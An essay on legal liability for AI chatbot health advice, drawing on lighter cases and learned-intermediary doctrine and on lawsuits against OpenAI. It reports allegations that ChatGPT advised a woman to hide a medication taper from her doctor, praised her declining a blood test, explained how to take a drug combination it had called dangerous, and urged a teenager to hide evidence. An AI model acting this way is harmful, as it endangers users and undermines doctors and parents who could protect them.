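Etkin and Joralemon argue that when a patient asks the chatbot directly, the reason for protecting the developer no longer applies and the developer has a duty to warn the patient, as vaccine makers did for people who took polio vaccine at clinics without a doctor. Etkin and Joralemon leave open whether courts will hold the developer liable under strict product liability, negligence or some other theory.

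They also consider an obvious objection, that patients have been bringing their doctors information from websites and relatives for years. They argue that chatbot advice is different because it responds to the user's own details, because models tend to go along with requests they should reject, and because patients resist being corrected on advice they drew out themselves in conversation. They do not claim that chatbots are less accurate than a good medical website. In one experiment they cite, lay people could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from a doctor's, and trusted both about equally. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5 per cent had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it.

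Better models alone will not replace a doctor's knowledge of the patient. In a 2026 Oxford study that ArentFox Schiff describes, chatbots diagnosed 94 per cent of cases correctly when researchers supplied all the clinical details. But people who worked through a case with a chatbot chose the right course of action less than half the time, largely because they left out symptoms and the chatbot did not ask about them.

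Many people who ask a chatbot about their health also have a doctor. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman in Seattle, took lamotrigine to prevent epileptic seizures. Her parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 27 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports their account, which no court has tested. Amazon had told Wan that it was eliminating her job, and she worried that the drug affected her speech and would hurt her in interviews. On 16 January, ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, allegedly began a plan to cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero over about 25 days.

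Before Wan's appointment with her doctor on 29 January, ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to disclose the taper. She declined a blood test that would have measured the drug, and the chatbot allegedly praised her decision. She died on or about 12 February, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her family also alleges that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions and described her symptoms as part of recovery, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026).

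The learned intermediary doctrine does not protect OpenAI merely because Wan had a doctor. The doctrine releases a maker that has adequately warned the doctor, and OpenAI has no ordinary way to warn its users' doctors. The need for a prescription did not protect Wan either, because she could stop taking lamotrigine without anyone's permission. The drug's label warns that abrupt withdrawal may bring more seizures, but her doctor could apply that warning only after finding out about the taper. If her parents' account is accurate, ChatGPT made the doctor less able to protect her.

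OpenAI has grounds to dispute that ChatGPT caused Wan's death. The same label recommends reducing the dose over at least two weeks, and the original plan was longer. People with epilepsy also sometimes die suddenly while taking their medicine. But the label's schedule is meant for patients whose doctor has decided they should stop and can watch for seizures. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the case heartbreaking and told The New York Times that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about a day after she died.

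### Should Wan's doctor have asked about ChatGPT?

Etkin and Joralemon think the more urgent consequence of chatbot advice is for doctors. Under malpractice law, a doctor breaches the standard of care by failing to do what a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty and circumstances would have done. Etkin and Joralemon argue that as courts come to see patients' use of chatbot advice as foreseeable, failing to ask about it may start to look like a breach.

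Part of this duty already exists. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires clinicians to find out everything a patient is taking, including supplements and herbal remedies. That covers a drug the patient takes on a chatbot's advice, but it does not fully cover a drug the patient is only considering, a prescribed drug the patient has stopped taking, or a diagnosis the patient has reached with a chatbot. Etkin and Joralemon would add an intake question about whether the patient has used an AI chatbot for advice about medicines or symptoms. The doctor should then evaluate that advice independently and record the reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

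Patients seldom volunteer this sort of information. Research on herbal and similar remedies found that patients did not disclose their use about two-thirds of the time, often because nobody asked. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 29 per cent said no patient had told them about using AI, and 30 per cent believed most of their patients used it.

Wan's appointment was close to the situation Etkin and Joralemon describe, and it suggests that a single question about chatbots may not achieve much, because a patient who has accepted advice to hide a taper may also hide where the advice came from. Still, that question sounds less like an accusation than one about skipped pills, and if Wan had answered it honestly, her doctor might have pressed for the blood test.

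A duty to ask would also give developers somebody else to blame. In the chloroquine case, the doctors' failings could not reduce the drug company's liability for a poor warning. That rule grew out of the learned intermediary doctrine, and a family suing outside the doctrine may not be able to rely on it. OpenAI could then argue that a doctor who never asked should bear a share of the loss, much as O'Hern let juries divide it when a drug company had advertised to patients. A large share would be hard to justify, because a doctor may have one short appointment, whereas Wan asked ChatGPT about problems with the taper at least 158 times, according to chat logs that The New York Times reported on and WPXI summarises.

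Etkin and Joralemon expect that as clinical AI improves, a doctor may also be liable for failing to consult it.

### The pharmacist as a model for the chatbot

Another proposal would hold a chatbot's developer to duties that American courts have gradually placed on pharmacists. Courts once treated a pharmacist as a clerk who filled the doctor's order without question. Decisions in four states moved away from that view:

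- Pennsylvania, *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986). A patient took dozens of headache suppositories because her prescription set no maximum dose. The court held that the pharmacy should have checked that she understood the limit or contacted the prescriber. The jury had put 65 per cent of the fault on the pharmacy.
- Indiana, *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994). A pharmacist must stop refilling a dangerous drug when a customer returns for it unreasonably faster than the prescription allows.
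- Illinois, *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002). A pharmacist overrode a computer alert that a customer was allergic to her prescribed drug. The court imposed a narrow duty to tell either the doctor or the patient about a danger that the pharmacy already knew of from its own records.
- Massachusetts, *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002). A pharmacy that chooses to give customers information about a drug must make it complete and accurate. CVS had handed out a short warning that omitted a significant side effect.

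These duties fit the allegations in *Wan* fairly well. According to her parents, ChatGPT had a lot of information about her illness, her drug and her symptoms, so a duty like the one in Illinois would require a warning but no new monitoring of users. The Indiana rule would treat her repeated questions as a pattern. The Massachusetts rule would apply to a tapering schedule given without a full explanation of the risk.

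An incomplete warning can do more harm than no warning, because it may suggest that someone has already taken the danger into account. The parents of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT recommended a combination of drugs to him (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026)). In his chat logs, ChatGPT first called the combination dangerous and then suggested how to take it.

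Under the pharmacist model, a chatbot should refuse only clearly dangerous requests and answer the rest fully. Its supporters fear that if a chatbot refused every question about drugs, people would turn to internet forums with worse information. That is plausible, but researchers have not yet measured where people go after a chatbot refuses, or whether they come to more harm.

The comparison is limited because a pharmacist, unlike ChatGPT, has a licence, a doctor's prescription to check against, and the doctor's telephone number. The pharmacist in *Happel* could have met the duty with one call to the doctor, whereas ChatGPT could only have warned Wan, who was by then trying to carry out a plan it had allegedly given her. But the comparison would still help the families if the court in San Francisco accepts OpenAI's contention that ChatGPT is a service, because pharmacists also provide a service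 and courts have held them liable for providing it negligently.

### What "consult a professional" messages achieve

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026, and his case has joined the coordinated proceeding. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he asked ChatGPT about numbness in his thigh in October 2024. It listed possible causes, explained when to seek care and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a test result in February 2025, it offered to help with a treatment plan and did not refer him to a doctor. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT gave such disclaimers less often the longer he used it.

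Winters alleges that ChatGPT eventually told him to stay in his recliner and limit his movement instead of seeking care for dizzy spells. In July 2025 he nearly died from blood clots in his lungs, which his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused. In a CBS News report excerpted on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website (2026), Pusateri answered that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it in place of medical care.

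Such a message does not put a professional between the chatbot and the user, because the developer tells the professional nothing and the user alone decides whether to see one. In law it is a warning to the user, and a court would have to consider whether it was adequate. Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at the firm Reed Smith who writes for defence lawyers, expects claimants to argue that a disclaimer fails when the product's design invites the use it warns against. An AI health feature could face that argument if it asks for a user's medical records and interprets them while its maker states that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Lanphear adds that the chatbot's replies can undo a disclaimer in the terms of use if they are inconsistent with it.

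Clear, repeated advice to see a doctor would help a developer most on causation. If ChatGPT had told Wan to speak to her doctor every time she asked about the taper, OpenAI could argue that no warning would have stopped her. The logs show that it did so only occasionally. For Winters, the early disclaimers may even hurt OpenAI, because they show that the model could give the right advice, which, on his account, it later stopped giving.

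The message also has to appear when it is needed. ArentFox Schiff reports a Mount Sinai evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, rated 51.6 per cent of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Its crisis message did not appear in 10 of 14 test scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has since released new models, and in May 2026 it reported a 71 per cent reduction in factual problems with health answers. A better model should recognise more emergencies, but the user still has to act on its advice.

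More specific referrals might work better than a standard line. For questions about drug use, the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) recommends that chatbots name addiction specialists and harm reduction services to lead the person back to a clinician. This is sensible advice for people who can get an appointment. But Winters had already seen several doctors, who he says largely dismissed his symptoms, so a reminder to see a doctor probably meant less to him than to someone who had not yet tried.

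### AI that renews or issues prescriptions

A Utah pilot lets an AI platform called Doctronic renew prescriptions for a defined list of non-controlled medicines. Etkin and Joralemon treat this as a third, narrower kind of AI prescribing and leave it aside because it raises separate questions about licences and about companies practising medicine. A renewal is a fairly easy case for warnings, because someone has already decided that the patient should take the drug. But the patient's health or other medicines may have changed since then, and if the software renews the prescription on its own, no doctor considers whether the drug is still suitable.

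Letting an AI system write new prescriptions would remove the doctor more completely. Suppose a state let one prescribe creams for a mild skin condition, and a physician approved every prescription at first, later reviewed decisions only after the fact, and finally checked just a sample. In the first stage, the physician could do everything the learned intermediary doctrine expects. In the second, the physician could correct a mistake but could no longer withhold the drug. In the third, no physician would consider most patients' cases. If one of those patients had a bad reaction, the cream's manufacturer would be in a position like Wyeth's at the polio clinics, and might struggle to argue that it had warned a prescriber who weighed the risk for that patient.

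A state could reduce the danger by limiting such a scheme to a narrow range of drugs and to conditions that are rarely serious. The trade-off might be acceptable for a skin condition, but it would be much harder to defend for epilepsy.

### Businesses and schools as intermediaries

An intermediary rule makes the most sense for organisations that build a chatbot on another company's model. Suppose a school offers 11-year-olds a chatbot that tutors them in mathematics. The school knows their ages, decides who may log in, and writes the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It can limit sessions, review conversations and send a distressed pupil to a counsellor. The model's developer may see only the text sent from the school's account.

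Suppose also that the developer knows its safeguards weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI has acknowledged about its own, according to ArentFox Schiff. A warning to the school would protect an 11-year-old better than a notice on the child's screen, because the school can end every session after half an hour, while the child can do very little with the information.

The school is unlikely to understand the model as well as its developer does, so the sophisticated intermediary test from *Webb* suits this arrangement better than the rule for prescription drugs. The test would give developers a reason to disclose weaknesses in detail, because a vague warning would not qualify them for the defence. Without such a rule, a developer could be liable whenever a deployer failed to pass on its warnings, so it might refuse small customers or impose the same restrictions on a school's tutor and a bank's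 help desk.

Whether a developer's reliance is reasonable would depend on the deployer. ArentFox Schiff advises health-care organisations to test AI tools against clinicians before using them, refer serious symptoms to licensed staff, and display warnings that users cannot dismiss. A developer could reasonably rely on a hospital that did all of this. It would have less reason to rely on a companion app that earns more the longer people talk, because a frank warning about dependence would reduce the app's revenue. Under *Webb*, such a commercial reason to keep quiet counts against the supplier.

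A model developer is also better placed than an asbestos supplier to warn users directly. It can train the model to give a warning, require deployers by contract to display one, and suspend the account of any deployer that removes it. Some dangers are beyond a deployer's control. A school can write instructions that discourage flattery, but it cannot retrain the model, so a warning to the school should not excuse the developer from fixing faults that no one else can fix.

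Even a generous version of this rule would not help OpenAI in *Raine*, *Wan* or *Winters*, because OpenAI itself ran ChatGPT in all three cases.

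## How have courts treated products that hurt unsupervised children?

When a chatbot's user is a child, the developer is likely to argue that the parents should have been watching. American courts have considered how far manufacturers may rely on parents to keep dangerous products away from young children, and they disagreed most clearly over cigarette lighters. In six lawsuits decided between 1992 and 2007, a child aged two to five got hold of an adult's lighter and started a fire that killed or badly burned a small child. The adults knew that lighters were dangerous, and the manufacturers usually conceded that they could have fitted a mechanism most small children cannot work. Some judges dismissed the claims, while others sent them to juries.

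### What the buyer expects and what a safer design costs

In March 1988 two families were sharing a house in rural Illinois, and all four adults smoked. Four-year-old Cori Smith set a small fire in her parents' bedroom with a lighter, and the adults told her never to play with lighters or matches. About a week later she woke before them, picked up a BIC lighter from a table in the living room and lit some papers in the bedroom where 22-month-old Tiffany Todd was sleeping. Tiffany died. The lighter was labeled "KEEP OUT OF REACH OF CHILDREN". BIC had developed a child-resistant prototype by then but did not sell one until 1992.

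Courts judged lighters like this by the consumer expectations test and the risk-utility test, which compares a design's dangers with its benefits. The Raines can use the same two tests in California. Disputes under the risk-utility test are usually about whether a safer design was worth the extra cost and inconvenience.

In *Todd v. Societe Bic, S.A.* (1994), the Seventh Circuit rejected, by six votes to five, a claim by Tiffany Todd's father that a Bic lighter was defectively designed. Judge Manion, writing for the majority, assessed the lighter by what an ordinary adult buyer would expect, which is that it makes a flame and that a flame held to paper starts a bigger fire. Todd's lawyers wanted the court to ask what any foreseeable user, including a child, would expect. Manion objected that small children expect almost nothing to hurt them, so that test would make a manufacturer liable every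 time a product injured a child.

That is a good reason not to ask what four-year-olds expect, but it does not explain why a manufacturer may ignore the danger to them. Under the risk-utility test, BIC would have had to justify its design in light of that danger, but Manion declined to apply the test to simple, obviously dangerous products. Otherwise, he reasoned, anyone cut by a kitchen knife could sue because the knife had no retractable sheath. Judge Flaum, dissenting, replied that people might once have said the same about medical syringes, which manufacturers had since begun to sell with retractable sheaths. Judge Cudahy, also dissenting, thought that lighters would inevitably injure some children and that the issue was whether the child or the manufacturer could better bear the cost.

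All eleven judges agreed that the lighter's warning was adequate. Tiffany's father had argued that the label should explain that flames attract children aged three to five, who will search cupboards and purses and ignore instructions. In the Seventh Circuit's *Todd v. Societe Bic, S.A.* (1993), an earlier ruling in the same case, Judge Easterbrook answered that parents who put the lighter where no child could get it would not need this information. He added that a longer label would need smaller type, so fewer people would read it. The adults had also seen Cori start a fire a week earlier, and Easterbrook could not imagine a printed warning that would have influenced them more.

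The Seventh Circuit was predicting how Illinois judges would rule, because the Illinois Supreme Court had declined to answer its questions about state law. The state court settled the matter 13 years later in *Calles v. Scripto-Tokai* (2007). Susan Calles had gone out for videos with her five-year-old, leaving three-year-old twins in bed and an 11-year-old watching television. One of the twins, Jenna, started a fire with an Aim N Flame utility lighter, and her sister Jillian died. Calles usually kept the lighter in the top kitchen cabinet, according to Quimbee's case summary for law students, *Calles v. Scripto-Tokai Corp*.

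The Illinois Supreme Court agreed with Manion about the first test, since the Aim N Flame had done what an adult would expect. But in the opinion published by FindLaw, it refused to exempt simple products with obvious dangers from the second test. The justices worried that an automatic exemption would let a manufacturer leave out a feasible safety feature, knowing that nobody could sue. Calles's experts estimated that child-resistant features would have added only a few cents to the cost of each lighter. Her awareness of the danger and her ability to prevent it counted in the manufacturer's favour but did not end the case.

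In *Calles v. Scripto-Tokai Corp*, Justice Karmeier (2007) wrote separately that the court did not need to reject the exemption for simple products, because he did not consider the Aim N Flame a simple product. He agreed that a jury should decide whether a safer design was feasible and whether the company had taken reasonable care.

### Intended users and foreseeable users

Pennsylvania law divided responsibility differently. In October 1985, while the household slept, three-year-old Kenneth Hempstead took a BIC lighter from his stepfather's trouser pocket and set fire to the bedding of 11-month-old Zachary Griggs. At the time, Pennsylvania's strict liability rules treated a product as defective only if it was unsafe for its intended use. In *Griggs v. Bic Corporation* (1992), the Third Circuit held that an intended use implies an intended user. The strict liability claim failed because toddlers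 were not intended users of lighters.

The family's negligence claim survived because a manufacturer owes a duty of care to anyone it can foresee hurting, including people it didn't intend to use the product. Judge Rosenn compared the danger with the cost of reducing it. Federal officials had estimated that children playing with lighters started home fires that killed an average of 120 people a year between 1980 and 1985. They put the annual cost of these fires at $300 million to $375 million, or 60 to 75 cents per lighter sold, when the average lighter cost less than a dollar. The only opposing interest Rosenn could identify was BIC's financial interest in leaving out the safety feature. He predicted that Pennsylvania's highest court would require child-resistant lighters if they were economically feasible.

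BIC argued that the Griggses were entirely responsible. They had twice disciplined Kenneth in the previous six months for trying to light matches or a lighter, and his mother had read BIC's warnings. The Third Circuit held that the parents' carelessness would release BIC only if it was a superseding cause, a later act that legally breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. A jury would have to consider whether BIC should have realised that some parents would be careless with lighters, and whether such carelessness was highly extraordinary. Few jurors would be likely to find it extraordinary that someone left a lighter in a pair of trousers overnight.

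Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters* (2003) on a fire started by a two-year-old that killed a woman and her two young sons. The Associated Press' *State high court rules in lawsuit over fire deaths* reported that the justices rejected the strict liability claim because the maker had not designed the lighter for children, but said a jury could decide whether the maker was negligent. The mother's knowledge that lighters are dangerous did not defeat the negligence claim, which covered the foreseeable danger to her sons.

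A dissent in *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters* called the duty an unreasonable burden on industry, since no regulation required child safety devices in 1990, when Cricket made the lighter. In 2005, the court limited the consequences of its ruling. According to LexPlug's *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters*, the court held that a lighter is fit for its ordinary purpose if it works safely as intended, even if foreseeable misuse makes it dangerous. It also refused punitive damages, which require outrageous conduct, for leaving out a safety feature.

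Pennsylvania has since rewritten its strict liability law, so the reasoning about intended users may no longer be reliable there (Duane Morris' *Pa. Supreme Court Adopts New Standards for Strict Liability Claims*). That reasoning was always easier to apply to lighters than to things made for children. In 1994 the same federal appeals court considered the case of a child who choked on a wooden block from a set marked for ages one and a half to five. The child was slightly younger than that, but the court held that the label did not necessarily stop the child from being an intended user (LexPlug's *Metzgar v. Playskool, Inc*).

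### Obvious dangers and parents who could have prevented them

Three-year-old Douglas Moore used his mother's BIC lighter to start a fire that severely burned his 17-month-old brother. BIC asked for a rule barring design claims over dangers obvious to a product's adult users, but the New Hampshire Supreme Court refused in *Kathleen Price v. BIC Corporation* (1997). It held that the obviousness of the danger and any warning were factors for a jury to weigh, along with the cost of removing the danger. A judge could still dismiss a claim if the product's usefulness completely outweighed its risk or if the risk was negligible. The court measured usefulness and danger for the public as a whole, and it did not treat the parents' duty to supervise as a bar to the claim.

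A jury then decided in November 1998 that the family had not proved a BIC lighter started the fire. Investigators had found a BIC lighter in the hallway near the burned couch and six lighters of other makes in the bedroom. In *Kathleen Price v. BIC Corporation* (1999), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire ordered a new trial because the judge thought the evidence clearly pointed to the BIC lighter. A family with saved chat logs should have less trouble proving which product was involved.

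Texas gave the manufacturer's arguments more weight but did not let any of them decide the case automatically. Rita Emeterio bought lighters without child-resistant mechanisms for her bar, although she knew that others had them. Her daughter, Gloria Hernandez, kept one in a purse on the top shelf of a closet. In April 1995, Hernandez's five-year-old daughter took it and started a fire that severely burned her two-year-old brother, Ruben.

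In the Texas Supreme Court's *Hernandez Ex Rel. Emeterio v. Tokai Corp* (1999), Justice Hecht measured a lighter's usefulness to the adults who were meant to use it. The relevant risk was that those adults would let a child get hold of one. He inferred from the record that children would certainly get hold of some lighters, though few compared with the number sold, and that the harm could be extreme. A Texas statute also required the claimant to prove that a safer, feasible alternative design existed, but that proof alone was not enough to win.

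Tokai, the manufacturer, argued that parents are far better placed than manufacturers to prevent these fires. Hecht agreed, but he treated this as a factor in weighing the product's risks against its utility and in deciding causation, not as a reason to reject every claim. He treated the obviousness of the danger the same way and saw no use in a special rule for simple tools. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had asked for his answer, then set aside the judgment Tokai had won.

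Hecht was more sympathetic to the idea that adults should be able to choose. A carpenter may want a nail gun that would be too dangerous for an amateur, and an experienced sailor may prefer a fast boat to a stable one. This argument is weaker when the person hurt made no choice, as with Ruben, who was burned after Emeterio chose the simpler lighter, which was more convenient for her.

In Hecht's survey of earlier decisions, most of the disagreement between courts came from the legal test they applied. Judges who relied on consumer expectations mostly dismissed claims about lighters, because an adult knows what a lighter does. Those who used the risk-utility test mostly left the decision to a jury, unless they exempted simple tools.

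### What happened after lighters became child-resistant

In 1993, while courts still disagreed, the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) voted unanimously to require child-resistant mechanisms on most cigarette lighters. It said it expected the rule to prevent about 100 deaths a year. The standard applied to lighters made or imported after 12 July 1994. Manufacturers must test unfuelled lighters with panels of children aged 42 to 51 months, and at least 85 per cent of the children must fail to work them within a set time.

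*Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard for child resistant* (Smith, Greene and Singh, 2002) compared fires started by children under five, whom the standard was meant to protect, with fires started by older children, whom it was not. Comparing only the total number of fires before and after 1994 would have been misleading, because people were also smoking less and buying more smoke alarms. If smoke alarms or public education had caused the decline, fires started by the two groups should have fallen at about the same rate.

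The researchers used reports that fire departments sent to the CPSC in 1985–87 and again in 1997–99. The second collection was larger, so they looked at how the mix of ages had changed:

| Who started the cigarette lighter fire | 1985–87 | 1997–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Child under five | 80 | 144 |
| Child of five or older | 33 | 154 |
| Share started by children under five | 71% | 48% |

Reported fires started by the older group grew by a factor of 4.7 between the two collections, compared with 1.8 for the younger group. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.39, or 0.42 after adjusting for population changes. The adjusted ratio means that children under five started 58 per cent fewer of these fires than they would have if their fires had increased at the older group's rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.62, so the true reduction could plausibly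 be between 38 and 77 per cent.

The researchers estimated that children under five started 2,400 cigarette lighter fires in American homes in 1998. Without the standard, there would have been about 5,700 (2,400 divided by 0.42), so it prevented about 3,300 that year. They also credited it with preventing 100 deaths, 660 injuries and $52.5 million in property damage. The Arizona Department of Health Services fact sheet *Fire safety* puts the cost of the mechanism at about five cents a lighter and the benefit to society at $4.

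The figure for deaths is less certain than the figure for fires because it assumes that the fires the standard prevented would have been as deadly as those that still happened. All three researchers worked for the CPSC, which had a stake in the result. But the estimate may be too low, since some homes still had older lighters and the mechanism may have stopped some five-year-olds too.

This is good evidence that a design change can prevent harm that warnings and supervision had failed to prevent. Parents had been reading "keep out of reach" for years, and if they had become more vigilant in general, the effect should have appeared in both age groups. But Smith and colleagues did not measure supervision, and nobody can count the fires that parents prevented by putting a lighter away. The researchers concluded that the standard was no substitute for parental supervision. Someone had disabled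 the mechanism on 13 of the 59 child-resistant lighters that investigators recovered from fires, and children under five still started cigarette lighter fires that killed an estimated 70 people in 1998.

A safety standard can also become a defence for manufacturers. In *BIC Pen Corporation vs. Carter*, a later Texas Supreme Court case, a five-year-old had set his sister's dress on fire with a lighter. BIC's lawyer argued that a significant percentage of children under five are expected to be able to work a child-resistant lighter, so the fire alone did not prove that this one was defective. The court had already ruled that the federal standard prevented the family from demanding a safer design than the government required.

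### A poison that did not look like one

Some household products, unlike lighters, are dangerous in ways that parents do not recognise. In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962), a mother in Virginia was polishing furniture and left the room for a few minutes. Her 14-month-old baby reached the bottle, drank some of the polish and died of chemical pneumonia. The label warned prominently that the polish was combustible, but the warning that it might be "harmful if swallowed, especially by children" appeared only after the directions for use. The mother had read only the first warning.

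The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected the manufacturer's argument that furniture polish was not meant to be drunk. It said a company selling a product for the home must anticipate what ordinarily happens there, including that small children put things in their mouths. A jury could find that the word "harmful" gave parents little idea that a small amount might kill, and that the mother had missed the warning because of where it was placed. The jury had awarded damages to the father and siblings but nothing to the mother.

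*Spruill* and *Todd* are compatible even though the families had opposite results. In *Todd*, Easterbrook dismissed the warning claim against BIC because the adults already knew everything a label could have told them. In *Spruill*, the Virginia mother did not know how poisonous the polish was, so she had no particular reason to take the bottle with her when she left the room. A manufacturer has a much better argument for blaming a parent's poor supervision if it first told the parent what to guard against.

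### A parent's responsibility for what happens online

The most explicit statement that parents should protect a child online came from a lawsuit against the social network MySpace. A 13-year-old girl in Texas joined the site by claiming to be 18. When she was 14, a 19-year-old man contacted her through it. They exchanged phone numbers and met, and he allegedly sexually assaulted her in 2006. She and her mother sued MySpace for failing to take basic precautions, such as checking users' ages.

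In *Doe v. MySpace* (2007), federal judge Sam Sparks dismissed claims that MySpace had failed to protect a girl from another person's crime. He held that Section 230 barred the claims because they sought to make MySpace liable for messages its users had exchanged. He also held that the company had no duty under Texas law to protect her from the crime, and wrote that if anyone had such a duty, it was her parents. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2008 under Section 230 alone, without deciding whether MySpace would otherwise have owed the girl a duty, so Sparks's remark about parents is one trial judge's opinion.

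A chatbot developer could quote that remark, but the girl in the MySpace case was harmed by a stranger who found her through the site. No stranger was involved in *Raine*, where the family objects to what OpenAI's own product wrote.

### Which parts of this apply to chatbots?

The arguments that worked best for BIC would not help OpenAI much, because a language model is not a simple product and most parents would not consider a homework aid obviously dangerous. The consumer expectations test could even help the Raines, since ChatGPT's danger, like the furniture polish's, is less obvious than a lighter's. Adults know that lighters start fires, but parents whose son uses a chatbot for geometry do not expect it to discuss methods of suicide with him.

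OpenAI would also struggle to argue that Adam was not an intended user, because it offers ChatGPT to teenagers and he began by using it for schoolwork. A warning to keep such a product out of reach of children would make no sense. The decision about the wooden blocks suggests that setting a minimum age may not be enough for a chatbot company to show that a younger child was not an intended user.

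If the court in San Francisco decides that ChatGPT is a service, the Raines will have to rely on negligence. The Pennsylvania cases show that such a claim can still succeed when the victim is a child, because negligence covered foreseeable child users whom strict liability left out. Those decisions do not bind a California judge, but their reasoning is not specific to lighters.

The cases are a poorer guide to how much supervision a court should expect. They concern children of five or younger, whom adults usually watch closely, and a parent can lock a lighter in a cupboard. A 16-year-old expects some privacy. One small fire alerted Cori Smith's parents to the danger, but a teenager's parents would have to read months of conversations to discover it. A chatbot, unlike a lighter, can also discourage a child from telling anyone. If the Raines prove that ChatGPT urged Adam to hide the evidence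 of his plans, OpenAI will find it harder than BIC did to blame the parents for not noticing.

A safer chatbot is harder to specify than a safer lighter. The lighter mechanism cost a few cents and adults could still use the lighter, but a chatbot can also do harm by refusing to answer. However, OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone at once, while BIC had to wait for people to use up their old lighters. If a developer introduced a safeguard only for users under 18, researchers could compare those users with adults, as Smith and colleagues compared younger and older children. Someone would first need to record which injuries followed a conversation with a chatbot, as fire departments record which fires a child started.

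## Can warnings and controls given to parents protect a child who talks to a chatbot?

A chatbot company that wants to rely on parents has to give them a warning they will understand and a way to act on it. Since September 2025, OpenAI has offered parents controls over a teenager's ChatGPT account and alerts about serious danger. OpenAI cannot use these tools to blame Adam Raine's parents, because he died more than five months before it released them. In suits over deaths after the release, OpenAI could argue that it had equipped the people best placed to protect the user, as drug companies argue about doctors.

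### How a parent differs from a physician

The learned intermediary doctrine assumes that a doctor knows more about the drug than the patient does. A parent often knows less about a chatbot than the child does, and may not know that the child uses one. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 64 per cent of parents did not know that their teenager had used generative AI.

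Parents know more about the individual user. They may know about a bereavement, a diagnosis or a week of bad sleep, and they see the child far more often than any doctor does. But they do not see the conversations, and OpenAI may hold months of messages in which a teenager describes feelings he or she has told nobody else.

Parents have weak control over a child's access to chatbots. OpenAI's policy requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the sign-up process does not check that they have it, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families. A parent can withhold a phone or block an app, but a teenager may still be able to use a school laptop or a friend's phone.

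The best argument for involving parents applies to alerts about individual children. An alert that a particular child is in immediate danger should go to an adult, because a child in crisis may be unable to act on it. A company can show a general warning, such as a notice about dependence on chatbots, to the teenager as easily as to the parent, or to both. Drug law has no close equivalent to alerts about individual children, since manufacturers do not monitor individual patients.

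### Would a warning to the parents have changed anything?

A family that sues over a missing warning must show that the warning would have prevented the harm. The most relevant recent ruling concerns social media. The plaintiff, K.G.M., alleged that Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat had harmed her mental health when she was a minor. The companies asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Superior Court of California, County of Los Angeles, refused all four requests in her *Ruling on Submitted Matter* of 5 November 2025, which sent the case towards trial.

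Meta argued that a warning would have made no difference, because K.G.M. had not read Instagram's terms of service before opening her accounts. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, pointed out that neither she nor her mother had read its terms either. Kuhl answered that K.G.M. was not asking for another paragraph in a document that nobody reads. K.G.M.'s expert on warnings thought they should be large and prominent. Meta did not dispute that K.G.M. and her mother had never seen a statement or warning about Instagram's safety.

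The mother learned of the dangers from the television programme *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter began using the apps. She testified that if she had known earlier, her daughter would not have had a phone. Kuhl thought a jury could find that warnings from ByteDance might eventually have alerted K.G.M., her mother or both.

To prove causation, K.G.M. had to convince a jury that someone would have noticed the warning, understood it and acted differently, and that this would have spared her at least some of the harm. Her mother's testimony supports each of these points, but any parent of an injured child might say the same in hindsight. Without a phone, K.G.M. might also have used the same apps on another device. Kuhl left it to a jury to decide whether the mother was right.

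Courts differ on whether to presume that people would have heeded a proper warning, as they do with warnings to doctors. Some make the presumption partly because claimants can easily say what they would have done, and such statements are hard to check. Federal judges applying California law have generally refused to make it. Kuhl relied on the evidence about this family and did not mention a presumption.

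The absence of a presumption that a warning would have been heeded hurts plaintiffs most when the user has died. Nobody can testify to what Adam Raine would have done after reading a warning about dependence, but his parents can testify to what they would have done. The Raines may therefore find causation easier to argue if they claim that OpenAI should have warned them than if they claim it should have warned their son. It would also be awkward for OpenAI to argue that parents are the right people to protect a teenager but that warning them would have achieved nothing.

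An alert about a particular child would make causation even easier to prove. A parent who reads that chatbots can foster dependence may not worry about a homework aid, but few parents would ignore a message that their son had been writing about suicide. A claim over a missing alert differs somewhat from a warning claim, because the alleged fault is the company's failure to notice and report something about one user. A court might treat it as a question of design or ordinary negligence.

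### How the controls work

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, is a set of protections within ChatGPT rather than a separate app. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company places users in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Teenagers get the content restrictions without a parent's involvement, but parental settings and alerts require a linked account. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes the process:

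1. The parent or the teenager sends an invitation by email or phone number, and the other accepts it. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time.
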